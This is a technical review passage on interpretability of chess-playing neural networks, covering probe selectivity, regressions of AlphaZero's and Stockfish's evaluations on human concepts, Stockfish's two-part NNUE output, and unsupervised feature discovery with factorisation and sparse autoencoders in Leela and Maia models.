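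Selectivity rests on the assumption that a representation cannot help a probe learn random labels, so any success on them must come from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes this because, in its experiment, a method that seemed highly selective by other measures scored 74% on random labels. A representation that clearly identifies each word makes any word-by-word labelling easier to learn, so a high score on random labels can reflect the representation as well as the probe. The same ambiguity arises in chess networks, because skip connections help preserve the details of the board. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly one can describe the labels given the activations, which takes the probe's complexity into account and needs less tuning. McGrath and colleagues mention this as a possible improvement on their method.

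### Probes and behaviour in Hex

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) directly compared what a network represents with what it does. They studied an AlphaZero-style program for Hex, another board game, in which two players take turns filling cells and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. They chose nine patterns that Hex players learn early on. The simplest is the bridge, two pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent takes one cell, the player can take the other, so the connection is safe.

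In a study of a network that plays Hex, researchers generated 2,500 boards for each pattern, about 2,000 for training and 500 for testing. The boards without the pattern had the same pieces placed at random. The researchers trained linear probes on every layer of the network at 21 points in its training. For the control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same way and trained new probes on the results. The rearranged boards contain the same information, but their patterns mean nothing in Hex. A probe that does equally well on both sets is detecting an arrangement of pieces that the network doesn't represent in any special way.

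Selectivity was high for patterns already connected to the sides of the board, where using the pattern wins at once, and slightly lower for patterns in open play. It was low for two patterns near the edge, even though the probes detected them easily. Lovering and colleagues suggest that these patterns are easy to spot on any board because they can occur in fewer places. Judged by accuracy alone, they would have looked like the network's best-learned concepts.

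The behavioural tests used 100 boards per pattern. On each board, the program wins if it replies correctly to a series of forcing moves, and loses otherwise. By the end of training, it could use all seven helpful patterns to win. The other two patterns mark cells that can't affect the result, so neither player should fill them. In the tests for these two patterns, the program still played a useless move 25% of the time, and the probes also did worse.

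That 25% does not necessarily mean the network fails to represent the consideration. Training rewards winning but not winning quickly, so a program that is sure to win is not penalized for wasting a move. In 49 of 100 continuations from one won position, the program took longer than necessary. A network can therefore represent a consideration without acting on it when the outcome doesn't depend on it.

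Another unexpected result was that, on average, the program started to pass the behavioural tests before the probes started to improve, where a start means a rise of 5% over the baseline. The likely reason is that the search can find the winning reply by playing out the moves, even if the network doesn't recognise the pattern. The network then learns the pattern by imitating the search. So correct play by the whole program doesn't prove that the network represents the concept. The tests are also weak because, as the paper acknowledges, a program could pass many of them just by blocking any chain that is about to win.

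Lovering and colleagues also found that patterns with immediate consequences were most decodable in the last layers, and long-term patterns in the middle ones. They see the same tendency in AlphaZero's chess plots, where being in check shows up late and imbalance early. This may also help explain why some considerations fade. The last layers have to produce a move, and a long-term asset may matter less there than a check the player must answer at once.

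### What a good score cannot show

The Hex study didn't test whether an error in the network's representation on a particular board leads to an error in play on that board. Without such a test, a probe can't show that the network uses the information it detects.

Pálsson and Björnsson tested how closely probe accuracy matches a feature's importance to play in Stockfish's own neural network. They retrained the network several times, each time leaving out every position with a certain feature, and had each new version play 9,000 games against the regular one. Without positions in which only one side has a pair of bishops, the network lost 21.7 Elo points, a measure of playing strength. Without the equivalent positions for knights, it lost only 10.0, although probes on the regular network detected the two features with nearly identical accuracy. Over six features, the accuracy of a linear probe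 had a correlation of 0.69 with the loss of strength. Subtracting the accuracy on an untrained network lowered the correlation to 0.64, so this control may not help show which features matter for play, even though it helps show what a network has learned. The best guide was how much probe accuracy dropped when the feature was left out of the network's training. With a neural probe, this drop had a correlation of 0.92 with the loss of strength. Six features are too few to put much trust in the exact figures, and few researchers can afford to retrain a large network for each concept.

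A good score also doesn't show that the probe has found the concept itself rather than something that tends to occur with it. In cases like the pinned queen, researchers can't settle this by changing one concept on the board while keeping the rest fixed. McGrath and colleagues suggest instead changing the activations that the probe relies on and observing the effect on later layers. This tests whether the network uses those activations, but it may push the network into a state that no real position would produce.

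### Decodable by accident, or hidden from the probe

A high probe score can be misleading even without correlated concepts. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, point out that with enough random features, a linear probe can recover almost any smooth function of the input. In their simulation, a probe on an untrained network about 100 units wide recovered two hidden coordinates with an r² close to 1, as good as on a trained network.

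In DINOv3, a vision model, probes for the positions of people and animals in a drawn scene reached an average r² of 0.88, against 0.33 for an untrained copy. But tuning the probe's penalty, instead of fixing it in advance, doubled the untrained copy's score to 0.66. A poorly tuned probe can therefore make an untrained baseline too low. McGrath and colleagues tuned the penalty for every probe, though for numerical concepts they chose from only three values.

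Kutluozen and colleagues recommend reversing the regression to predict the activations from the concepts. If the concepts account for most of the variation in a layer, they are central to how the network organises its inputs. If they account for little, they may be just one of countless things that can be read from the layer. In the simulation, this reverse score was 0.99 for a network trained with a strong penalty on large weights and about 0.2 for an untrained one, although ordinary probes did equally well on both. For DINOv3, it was 0.18, compared with 0.02 for the untrained copy. By this measure, training had added real structure, but most of what the model computes is unrelated to the objects' positions.

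Kutluozen and colleagues also test whether a probe trained on one style of drawing works on another. The correlation between DINOv3's predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65, so the probe partly transferred. A chess equivalent would be to train a probe for king safety on ordinary games and test it on a conflict set. A low reverse score would not be surprising in chess, because a network that plays well has to compute much besides king safety, and one number per position can account for only a small part of 16,384 activations. Kutluozen and colleagues expect interventions based on directions that fail their tests to work on familiar inputs but not on unfamiliar ones, though they have not yet tried this.

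Low scores can also mislead. *Excess Separability* (2026) treats a negative result as weak evidence that a property is absent, because it shows only that the property is not *linearly* decodable at one point in the network. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites a non-linear probe that recovered grammatical structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages. According to *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), a probe's performance also depends on sample size and the share of inputs that contain any evidence of the property.

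In chess, the share of positions where a score is nonzero can be very small. Sandmann and colleagues note that many of Stockfish's sub-scores are zero whenever the relevant pieces are missing. The bonus for passed pawns, for example, is zero when there are none. A probe for such a score learns from only a fraction of the positions, so a low r² may be due more to the shortage of examples than to the network. The endgame versions of the queen and space scores are zero in every position, which makes the denominator of r² zero and leaves r² undefined for any probe on any network.

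## Estimating how much weight each consideration gets

A consideration can be easy to read from a network's activations yet have little effect on its output. To estimate how much weight each one gets, McGrath and colleagues tried to reproduce AlphaZero's value output using only a weighted sum of concept scores.

### Predicting the value output from concept scores

The method takes a list of concept scores **c** for each position, computed from the board, and fits the formula

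$$\hat v = \tanh(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{c} + b).$$

Here **w** holds one weight per concept, b is a constant, and tanh is the function with which AlphaZero's value head squashes its own result into the range from −1 to +1. Fitting adjusts **w** and b to minimise the average absolute error

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\hat v_n - v_n\right|$$

over 100,000 positions, and another 30,000 serve as a test. McGrath and colleagues repeated the fit for each saved copy of the network, so they could follow the weights through training.

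They chose absolute error because squared error gave piece values that were systematically too low. Unfinished exchanges are a likely cause. Suppose one side is a queen ahead in ten positions. In nine of them v is 0.9, and in the tenth the opponent is about to recapture, so v is 0. Absolute error is smallest at the median, 0.9, while squared error is smallest at the mean, 0.81. After inverting tanh, the mean gives the queen a weight 23% lower than the median does. When Pálsson and Björnsson later tried both errors on Stockfish, in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, squared error again gave lower piece values, but only slightly.

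One set of fits used only the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. Another used six of Stockfish 8's sub-scores: material, imbalance, king safety, mobility, threats and space. McGrath and colleagues divided each sub-score by its standard deviation, so that a weight measures the effect of a typical difference between positions. Otherwise a sub-score with small numerical values could get a large weight just because of its scale.

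### The order in which AlphaZero's weights appeared

After 128,000 training steps, the weights on AlphaZero's piece counts had moved close to the standard values in Shannon's formula, although its training did not include those values.

Material was the first of the six sub-scores to gain weight, starting at 16,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed from 32,000 steps, around when probes began to recover many of the same concepts from the layers. Space gained weight late and never had much. Imbalance received a small negative weight.

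These dates are approximate. Elsewhere in the paper, McGrath and colleagues place most of the learning about material between 10,000 and 30,000 steps and say that mobility enters over the same period. The dates also depend on how often the program replaced the network that generated its training games. It did so every 1,000 steps, and a faster or slower schedule would have shifted them.

The network's choice of moves changed soon after the weight on material did. For the first 25,000 steps, the policy head spread its probability almost evenly over the possible opening moves. By 60,000 steps, four standard replies to White's king's pawn opening had 80% of the probability, up from 20%. A good opening gives a small advantage, which is little help to a player who then gives away pieces, so it makes sense that the network learned piece values first.

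Kramnik independently found the same order when he studied games between saved copies, with material improving first and king safety second. In his view, the copy from step 16,000 lost pieces through bad exchanges in complicated positions, while the 32,000 copy underestimated the 64,000 copy's attacks and overestimated its own. King safety mattered again in the next match. The 128,000 copy was much better at judging which attacks would succeed, so it sometimes accepted a sacrificed piece, defended, and won with the extra material.

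A single weight on king safety could easily miss that last improvement. A player that learns which attacks work gives an exposed king more weight in some positions and less in others, and the two changes can cancel out in the fit.

Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero learned tactics before positional play. McGrath and colleagues suggest that this is because positional advantages take many moves to produce results. Early in training, the network rates nearly every move as plausible, so the search is spread across too many moves to look far ahead. Space, the most positional of the six sub-scores, emerges late, which fits this explanation. People also learn chess in this order, so Kramnik may have been quick to recognise it.

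### From weights to an exchange rate

Suppose a fit gives material a weight of 0.9 and king safety a weight of 0.3, and the two scores have standard deviations of 250 and 60 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). These numbers are invented. Dividing each weight by its standard deviation gives the effect of a single centipawn, which is 0.9/250 = 0.0036 for material and 0.3/60 = 0.0050 for king safety. The exchange rate is the ratio

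$$R = \frac{w_k/s_k}{w_m/s_m} = \frac{0.0050}{0.0036} \approx 1.4,$$

where k stands for king safety, m for material and s for a standard deviation. One centipawn of king safety makes up for about 1.4 centipawns of material. The tanh doesn't appear because it dampens both effects equally.

Material has three times the weight of king safety, even though a centipawn of material counts for less than a centipawn of king safety. Material varies much more from one position to the next, so it accounts for more of the variation in v. The weights 0.9 and 0.3 are the right numbers for explaining why AlphaZero rates one position above another in a typical collection, and R is the one for predicting which trades it would accept.

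Stockfish's sub-scores already include its programmers' weighting, so an R of 1 would mean that the network gives king safety and material the same relative weight as Stockfish does. If White is 100 centipawns ahead in material and 80 behind in king safety, Stockfish's sum is +20. The network in the example gets 100 × 0.0036 − 80 × 0.0050 = −0.04, a score in Black's favor.

### Why exchange rates are unstable

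When two concepts have a correlation of ρ, the sampling variance of each weight grows by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²). For a correlation of 0.6, that factor is only about 1.6, which is manageable with 100,000 positions. Correlation is a bigger problem when a label is also imperfect.

Suppose the weights of 0.9 and 0.3 are correct for king safety as the network measures it, and that this measure has a correlation of 0.6 with material. Stockfish's king safety score is a noisy version of this measure and shares only half of its variation. If we ignore the tanh and fit by least squares, king safety gets a weight of 0.17 instead of 0.30, and material rises from 0.90 to 1.01 because it stands in for the part of king safety that Stockfish's score misses. R falls from 1.4 to 0.7, so a network that values king safety more than Stockfish does would appear to value it less.

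Leaving out a concept has a similar effect. The six sub-scores in the AlphaZero fit don't include passed pawns, so their contribution to v can end up in the weights of scores correlated with them. The small negative weight on imbalance may be another by-product, since imbalance depends on the same piece counts as material.

Exchange rates also change during a game. Pálsson and Björnsson found that in both Stockfish's handwritten evaluation and its network, the other pieces lose value relative to pawns as the board empties. The standardised weights are even more sensitive to the choice of positions. If the standard deviation of king safety fell from 60 to 30 centipawns in endgames, its weight would halve to 0.15, even if each centipawn still counted as much as before.

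The formula assumes that R is the same in every position. An exposed king is only a problem if the opponent has pieces to attack it with, and a weighted sum cannot express this. One remedy is to add the product of king safety and the number of attackers, a, as an extra concept. If the effect of a centipawn of king safety were 0.001 + 0.002a, R would be about 0.3 with no attackers, 1.4 with two and 1.9 with three. The simpler fit might give 1.4 for all positions.

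With such refinements, two networks that return the same v for every position still get the same weights, even if one calculates a king-safety score and the other has memorised thousands of attacking patterns.

The weights also describe only the value head, but the policy head can decide between moves that the concepts don't separate. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times and looked at its reply to the Ruy Lopez, a popular opening. Two of the runs gave between 85% and 90% of the probability to a quiet pawn move, and the other two gave about 90% to a knight move that attacks White's centre. The two replies are roughly equal in opening theory. Later work on Leela Chess Zero measures preferences directly from such move probabilities.

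### Stockfish's two-part evaluation

In Stockfish, part of the weighing is in the source code. Sobczyk (2021), in *Dev Builds » 20210518-1606*, introduced separate outputs for material and position, which the code calls `psqt` and `positional`. `psqt` is short for "piece-square table", a list of what each piece is worth on each square, and the engine's diagnostic display labels this output "Material". The `positional` output comes from several further layers.

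The formulas below are from a copy of Stockfish's evaluation code with a 2026 copyright date. It has no release number, but it predates Stockfish 19, because it still uses a second, smaller network that Stockfish retired in that release. The engine first combines the two outputs:

`nnue = (125 * psqt + 131 * positional) / 128`

Call the two outputs p and q, the result n, and the disagreement between the outputs d = |p − q|. The code then makes two adjustments,

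$$n' = n\left(1-\frac{d}{18236}\right), \qquad o' = o\left(1+\frac{d}{476}\right),$$

where o is the *optimism*, a number that the search passes to the evaluation. Finally, with M for the total material of both sides, the score is

$$E = \frac{n'(77871+M)+o'(7191+M)}{77871}.$$

If p = +300 and q = −200 in the engine's internal units, the weighted sum is (37,500 − 26,200)/128, or about 88. The two outputs disagree by 500, which lowers the weighted sum to 86 and raises an optimism of +40 to 82. With M = 15,000, the final score is about 126. The next table compares this with a position where the weighted sum is also 88 but the two outputs agree.

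| | Optimism +40 | Optimism −40 |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs agree (d = 0) | 116 | 94 |
| Outputs disagree (d = 500) | 126 | 79 |

The disagreement reduces the network's own score by only 2 or 3%. Its main effect is to widen the gap between the optimistic and pessimistic scores from about 23 points to 47, so in a conflicted position the engine gives much more weight to the optimism or pessimism that the search supplies.

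A point of the positional output counts for about 1.05 times as much as a point of the material output, since their weights are 131 and 125. A copy of Stockfish's code from 2025 has the same two weights, although its constants for the disagreement are 468 and 18,000. This ratio only compares the two outputs. How much a rook or an exposed king is worth depends on the thousands of trained parameters that produce p and q.

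In the early-2026 version, material also helped determine which network evaluated a position. When the plain material difference passed a threshold, the engine used the smaller network first, and used the larger one only if the score was close to zero. The developer anematode (2026) removed this arrangement in *Dev Builds » 20260504-0632*, citing a game with a *fortress*, a defensive set-up that the side with more material cannot break down. The engine seemed to misjudge the fortress because the material imbalance sent every position to the smaller network. The removal narrowly failed two of the project's tests for loss of strength, so the argument for it was also that it simplified the code.

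### What the "material" output measures

The label "material" suggests a piece count, and the developers had something like that in mind. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, they connected this output directly to the input so that the network would better learn positions with unbalanced material. The previous network's scores had been too close to zero in such positions, according to the release notes reposted in *chess engine stockfish 21051818* (2021). Training started with the classical piece values in this part of the network.

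It did not have to keep them, and the inputs allow for much more than a piece count. *Stockfish NNUE* describes the network of 2020, in which each input stands for a combination of one king's square, a type of piece, and that piece's square. There are 64 × 641 = 41,024 inputs for each king. Later versions have refined this scheme but kept its basic idea. The material output adds up one learned number for every combination on the board. It can therefore reflect aspects of king safety, because a queen can be worth more near the enemy king and a pawn can be worth more when it shelters its own king.

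The sum can relate each piece to a king, but it gives two rooks no bonus for protecting each other. This limit may have loosened in November 2025, when sscg13 (2025), in *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949*, added inputs for pairs of pieces in which one attacks the other. If these inputs also feed the material output, that output can include threats as well.

In the sample position archived by NextChessMove, Black is a pawn ahead. The network's eight versions of the material output range from 0.25 to 3.38 pawns for that lead, whereas a piece count would always give the same number.

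Sobczyk's display also estimates the value of each individual piece by removing it and evaluating the position again. This uses the whole evaluation, so it doesn't isolate the material output, but it does show how closely material and position are connected. White's five pawns are worth between 0.50 and 2.33. One of Black's pawns has a negative value to Black, whose position would improve by 1.17 without it. This pawn stands between Black's rook and White's king. (Removing it would leave White in check with Black to move, which cannot happen in a legal game, so the exact figure means little.)

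Researchers could test the label further by moving a pawn from in front of the king to the other side of the board and comparing the material output before and after. The pieces are the same, so a pure measure of material would not change. Repeating this over many positions would show how much of the output depends on where the pieces are.

The two outputs are weaker evidence of separate considerations inside a trained model than they seem, because engineers separated them by design and training only taught the network to produce each one.

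The engine's history suggests that the positional output matters even when one side is far ahead. At first, Stockfish skipped it in some positions and used only the material output, to save time. Nicolet (2021), in *Dev Builds » 20210526-2321*, removed the shortcut eight days after the new network arrived. In tests, better evaluations appeared to make up for the lost speed.

### Comparing the network with the handwritten evaluation

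Pálsson and Björnsson used Stockfish 14.1, which contained both the network and the old handwritten evaluation. They drew 100,000 random positions from a dataset generated by Leela Chess Zero and recorded each position's two scores and the thirteen terms of the handwritten evaluation. They then predicted the network's score from these terms, much as McGrath and colleagues had done for AlphaZero, but with an ordinary linear regression.

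Pálsson and Björnsson compared the importance of the terms using *Shapley values*, which share credit among correlated concepts. Take the earlier example, with weights of 0.9 and 0.3 and a correlation of 0.6. Material alone predicts the output with an r² of 0.95, king safety alone reaches 0.58, and together they reach 1. Material therefore raises r² by 0.95 if it is added first and by 0.42 if it is added second. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.69, and king safety gets the remaining 0.31. Thirteen terms can be added in too many orders to try them all, so Pálsson and Björnsson used a sample of the orders.

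| Term | Network | Handwritten | Share of network's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.412 | 0.573 | 55.0% |
| Winnable | 0.187 | 0.147 | 25.0% |
| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 0.045 | 7.3% |
| Imbalance | 0.040 | 0.076 | 5.3% |
| Mobility | 0.023 | 0.035 | 3.1% |
| King safety | 0.019 | 0.086 | 2.5% |
| Threats | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.5% |
| Other six terms | 0.009 | 0.026 | 1.2% |
| Total | 0.749 | 1.000 | |

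"Winnable" reduces the score in endgames that are hard to win, such as a queen against a rook. The last column and the totals are calculated from the published values.

Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that the network puts less weight on material than the handwritten evaluation does, but the table supports this only weakly. The handwritten score is the sum of the terms, so they explain all of it. They explain less of the network's score, which lowers nearly every number in the network's column. As a share of what the terms explain, material is almost the same, at 55% for the network and 57% for the handwritten evaluation. The fall in king safety, from 8.6% to 2.5%, is far too large to explain this way, and passed pawns clearly get more weight in the network.

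The paper is also inconsistent about how much variation the terms explain. Shapley values add up to the r² of all the terms together, which would be about 0.75 here, but the text gives the variation explained as less than 50%. On either figure, the thirteen terms don't account for a good deal of what the network computes.

The Winnable term has a lower regression weight for the network than for the handwritten evaluation, but a higher Shapley value. The two measures can disagree because a regression weight describes a term's effect with the other terms held fixed, while a Shapley value also gives the term credit for what it shares with the others. Anyone who claims that a network "cares more" about something should therefore specify which measure they used.

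A second regression used piece counts and simple yes/no features. Other things being equal, the network rated a position higher for a side that had two bishops, connected rooks, control of an open file, or an opponent with doubled pawns. Human players are typically taught to value the same features.

Pálsson and Björnsson also trained linear probes on the network's input and first hidden layer. They went no deeper because after that layer each position passes through only one of eight sub-networks. Every term was easier to recover from the hidden layer than from the input. The score for Winnable, the second most important term by Shapley value, more than quadrupled, while the score for space, one of the least important, hardly changed. Material was easy to recover at every stage of the game. King safety and threats were harder to recover, though less so with many pieces on the board.

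So by both methods, the old king-safety score has little to do with what the network computes. The network still accounts for threats to the king, however. Pálsson and Björnsson picked out positions where the network and the handwritten evaluation gave a clear advantage to opposite sides, and examined them by hand. The network was better at recognising forks, mating attacks and pawns about to promote. The handwritten evaluation often exaggerated the danger when a rook or queen could attack the king at once, and the network's evaluation of these attacks was more realistic.

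They conclude that the network has found a different and more effective way to evaluate king safety. The claim that it is different is well supported, but the claim that it is more effective rests on a reading of selected positions. A deep search of every position in the group would show more reliably which evaluation was right. The network's greater playing strength doesn't prove that it evaluates king safety better, since that strength could come from better judgement of passed pawns or anything else. To find out what the network computes in place of the old score, researchers need methods that don't start from a list of human concepts.

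## Finding considerations that nobody labelled in advance

A labelled probe can test only for concepts someone has already named, and a strong network may use different ones. Suppose one part of a chess network responds to pieces that can reach the enemy king in two moves, and another responds to pawn cover that a pawn advance could remove. A probe for king safety could add the two together and score well without revealing that the network represents them separately. To avoid this kind of bias, McGrath and colleagues also examined AlphaZero's activations without using labels.

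### Factorising AlphaZero's activations

Their method was *non-negative matrix factorisation*. It looks for a small set of patterns, called factors, and describes each square's 256 activations, none of which is negative, as a weighted sum of them. McGrath and colleagues took 10,000 positions, stacked all their squares into a matrix **Z** with 640,000 rows and 256 columns, and solved

$$\min_{\boldsymbol{\Omega},\,\mathbf{F}\,\ge\,0}\ \lVert \mathbf{Z}-\boldsymbol{\Omega}\mathbf{F}\rVert^2.$$

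Each row of **F** is one factor, and each row of **Ω** holds one square's weights on the factors. The researchers used 36 factors per layer. To interpret a factor, they drew its weights on the board for several positions and looked for what the highlighted squares had in common.

One factor in the first layer marks diagonal moves of up to three squares. Another, in layer 3, counts how many of the opponent's pieces can move to each square, which would help in judging exchanges. A third seems to mark good moves for the player, including the capture of an undefended queen. Only the third comes close to an evaluation. The 20 layers gave 720 factors, and most of those in the later layers remain unexplained.

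The ban on negative numbers makes factors easier to interpret, because they can add up but never cancel. But it also makes trade-offs harder to represent, because a reason against a move cannot appear as a negative weight. It needs its own factor, and 36 factors may be too few.

### Concept vectors from AlphaZero's search

Schut and colleagues started from AlphaZero's decisions. Something should distinguish the positions in the line of play that its search prefers from those in a line that it rejects. The study's journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, sets out the calculation. Let **z**ₜ⁺ be a layer's activations t moves into the preferred line, and **z**ₜ⁻ those at the same depth in the rejected one. The method looks for a vector **v** that solves

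$$\min\ \lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad \mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{z}_t^{+}\ \ge\ \mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{z}_t^{-}\quad\text{for all } t\le T.$$

As with the linear probes, the L1 norm keeps **v** sparse. A vector of zeros satisfies these inequalities, so a working version also needs a margin between the two sides. For plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed. Adding rejected lines that branch off later in the sequence rules out some accidental solutions.

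Many vectors still satisfy the constraints by chance, because a line ten moves deep gives at most a few dozen inequalities in a space of thousands of dimensions. Most of the selection therefore depends on two filters. The *teachability* filter keeps a vector if seeing example positions helps another network that lacks the concept play similar positions better. The *novelty* filter keeps only vectors that contain information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones.

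One surviving concept involves a clear trade-off. In the example position, White's queen and rooks are aimed at a weakened black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen and regroups on the other side of the board. This eases the immediate pressure and gives Black time to reorganise, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as manoeuvres that span the board, and warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

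Four leading grandmasters then studied examples of the concepts and found AlphaZero's moves more often afterwards. This is good evidence that the examples were instructive, although four players is a small sample. It is weaker evidence that each vector represents a single consideration. AlphaZero by definition rates the preferred line more highly, so a vector that only tracked the overall evaluation would satisfy most of the inequalities. The novelty filter should remove the most obvious such vectors, since evaluations vary in human games too, but a vector could still mix the overall evaluation with something more specific.

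### How a sparse autoencoder works

Factorisation describes each square with fewer numbers than the network uses, while a *sparse autoencoder* describes it with more. The method is based on the assumption that a layer with 1,024 numbers per square can represent far more than 1,024 properties if only a few apply at once. Each property has its own direction in the activations, and the directions overlap, which makes single activations hard to interpret. The autoencoder is meant to recover these directions, called *features*.

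For a list of activations **x**, it computes

$$\mathbf{a}=\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{W}_e\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}_e),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}=\mathbf{W}_d\,\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}_d,$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The list **a** has one entry per feature, and the columns of **W**_d are the features' directions. Training adjusts only the autoencoder, to minimise

$$L=\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i a_i$$

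averaged over many positions. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises active features. If λ is 0.1, a feature with an activation of 2 costs 0.2, so it pays to use that feature only if it lowers the squared error by more than 0.2. The columns of **W**_d need a fixed length. Otherwise training could halve every activation, double every column, and halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

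A *transcoder* has the same form, but it predicts a network component's output from that component's input. Its features therefore describe steps in a computation rather than the contents of a layer.

### Features in chess transformers

Recent chess networks are mostly transformers. They keep a list of numbers for each square, called the *residual stream*. Each layer has two components that add their outputs to these numbers. Attention moves information between squares, and an MLP (a small neural network) processes each square separately.

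Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, broke down the MLPs and attention in BT4, a 15-layer network from the Leela Chess Zero project. They used transcoders for the MLPs and a similar sparse module for attention, each with 16,384 features per layer. Their version keeps the 30 largest activations on each square and sets the rest to zero, instead of using a sparsity penalty. Three chess players rated how consistent the features were from 1 to 5. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, compared with 2.05 for individual MLP neurons.

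Lin and colleagues also selected some features, wrote a rule for each, and checked the rules against the board. In the table, precision is how often the rule holds when the feature is active, and recall is how often the feature is active when the rule holds. Layer numbers start at 0, so layer 14 is the last.

| Where the feature is active | Layer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| An enemy knight | 0 | 100% | 100% |
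| A square where the enemy queen threatens mate | 1 | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| A queen exchange | 5 | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| An enemy piece that a pawn can capture | 6 | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| The destination of the network's top move | 14 | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| Every square, if the predicted value is above 0.8 | 14 | 89.9% | 41.6% |
| Every square, if the predicted value is below −0.8 | 14 | 83.1% | 77.7% |

Most of these features are descriptive, representing what is on the board or what could happen next. Only the last two are *evaluative*, meaning that they represent how good the position is for the player. They represent this only as an overall evaluation, without the considerations behind it.

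In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-3, a transformer that predicts which move a human player of a given rating would choose. They trained a transcoder on two of its eight layers. The transcoder's sparsity penalty scales each feature's activation by the length of the feature's direction, then applies tanh. Since tanh levels off, the penalty is only slightly larger for a very active feature than for a moderately active one, which reduces the pressure to shrink strong activations during training.

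Monroe and colleagues annotated the first 20 features of each layer. The features are in arbitrary order, so this is close to a random sample, which makes cherry-picking less of a concern. Of 38 published descriptions, six read "not interpretable" and a seventh describes a feature that is only partly interpretable. Many of the rest describe plain facts, such as an enemy knight pinned by a bishop. A few sound more like judgements: a vulnerable king in the corner, an enemy king in danger of mate on the back rank, a bishop on a strong diagonal. These features are the best candidates for parts of king safety and piece activity. But the annotators chose the words "vulnerable" and "strong", and the study did not test whether the features affect Maia-3's evaluation or its moves.

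The transcoder of Monroe and colleagues covers only layers 3 and 4, and two layers may also be too few. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* measures how switching off each of the 128 attention heads (the parallel units that make up attention) in a smaller Maia-3 changes the score of a particular move, with the model's adjustable rating set to 19 values from 700 to 2500. As the rating rose, the average depth of the heads that mattered increased by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by just over half a layer for forks by other pieces. One head in layer 2 contributed about the same at every rating. The contributions of two others, in layers 5 and 7, grew four- to eightfold and together reached 30% of the total effect for knight forks. The transcoder would miss whatever these later heads add.

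The shift was not specific to hard choices between considerations. Quiet moves and blunders also came to depend on deeper heads, and in sacrifice puzzles, the solution shifted no more than the best alternative move. Because this experiment measured attention heads rather than features, it shows where the computation moved but not which considerations it involved.

### Testing whether a feature is a consideration

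A feature that takes part in a trade-off should move the evaluation, do so across many positions, and sometimes lose to other features. For a feature with activation a and direction **d**, its contribution to the value output at position P is

$$\Delta(P)=v(\mathbf{h})-v(\mathbf{h}-a\,\mathbf{d}),$$

where **h** stands for the activations at that point in the network. This contribution should be larger than for random features of similar size. Its sign should stay the same, or change for a reason that one can state.

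Suppose that removing an "exposed enemy king" feature lowers v in 900 of 1,000 positions, by 0.15 on average. In 200 of those 900, v is negative anyway because the player is a rook down. If removing the features that record the missing rook makes v positive in those positions, the exposed king and the missing rook weigh against each other. The high-value feature in BT4 would fail this test because it is active mainly where v already exceeds 0.8, so it can rarely be outweighed. The feature for the top move's destination also fails, because the network has usually selected that move by the time the feature is active.

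Nobody has yet run the whole test on these networks. Lin and colleagues measured effects on move probabilities rather than on v. In each of 100 random positions, they varied the strength of ten features and found that the probability of the top move changed almost in proportion to feature strength. About as many features lowered that probability as raised it, so the network usually chooses a move despite many features that count against it. It is still unknown whether a given feature pushes in the same direction from one position to the next.

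Lin and colleagues' main case study looks like a trade-off between attack and safety. White can checkmate at once with the queen, but BT4 gives this move a probability of only 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gives to a pawn capture. Switching off the feature for the pawn in front of White's king raised the probability of the checkmating move to 90.6%, almost the same as removing the pawn from the board. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network overrates its defensive set-up and so undervalues the win. They attribute this partly to a queen-exchange feature, which weakened when the pawn feature was off. But suppressing the queen-exchange feature directly, at double strength, raised the probability by only 3.6 percentage points, compared with about 62 for switching off the pawn feature. The pawn clearly matters in this position, but why it matters is still mostly unexplained.

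*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tests more positions, using Maia-2, the predecessor of Maia-3. In each position, the model blunders at a low rating setting and finds the best move at a high one. Amplifying autoencoder features associated with the relevant chess concepts raised its accuracy at the lowest ratings from 14.4% to 42.7%, while amplifying random features raised it only to 16.3%. Probes for 172 concepts were about 96% accurate on average, and their accuracy changed little across ratings. The rating setting therefore seems to change how much the concepts affect the model's move, but not how well they can be decoded. However, the low-rated move in these positions was always a mistake, usually because it failed to deal with one of the concepts. A conflict set would also need positions where responding to a threat is wrong because something else matters more.

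### Labels, splitting and completeness

Features found without labels still have to be labelled afterwards, by someone who looks at the positions where a feature is most active and describes what they share. The feature for mate threats in BT4 is inactive in nine out of ten cases that fit its description. Lin and colleagues attribute such low recall to descriptions that are too coarse, which is plausible, but a wrong description could also produce it. Checking positions where the feature is only moderately active would help distinguish the two explanations.

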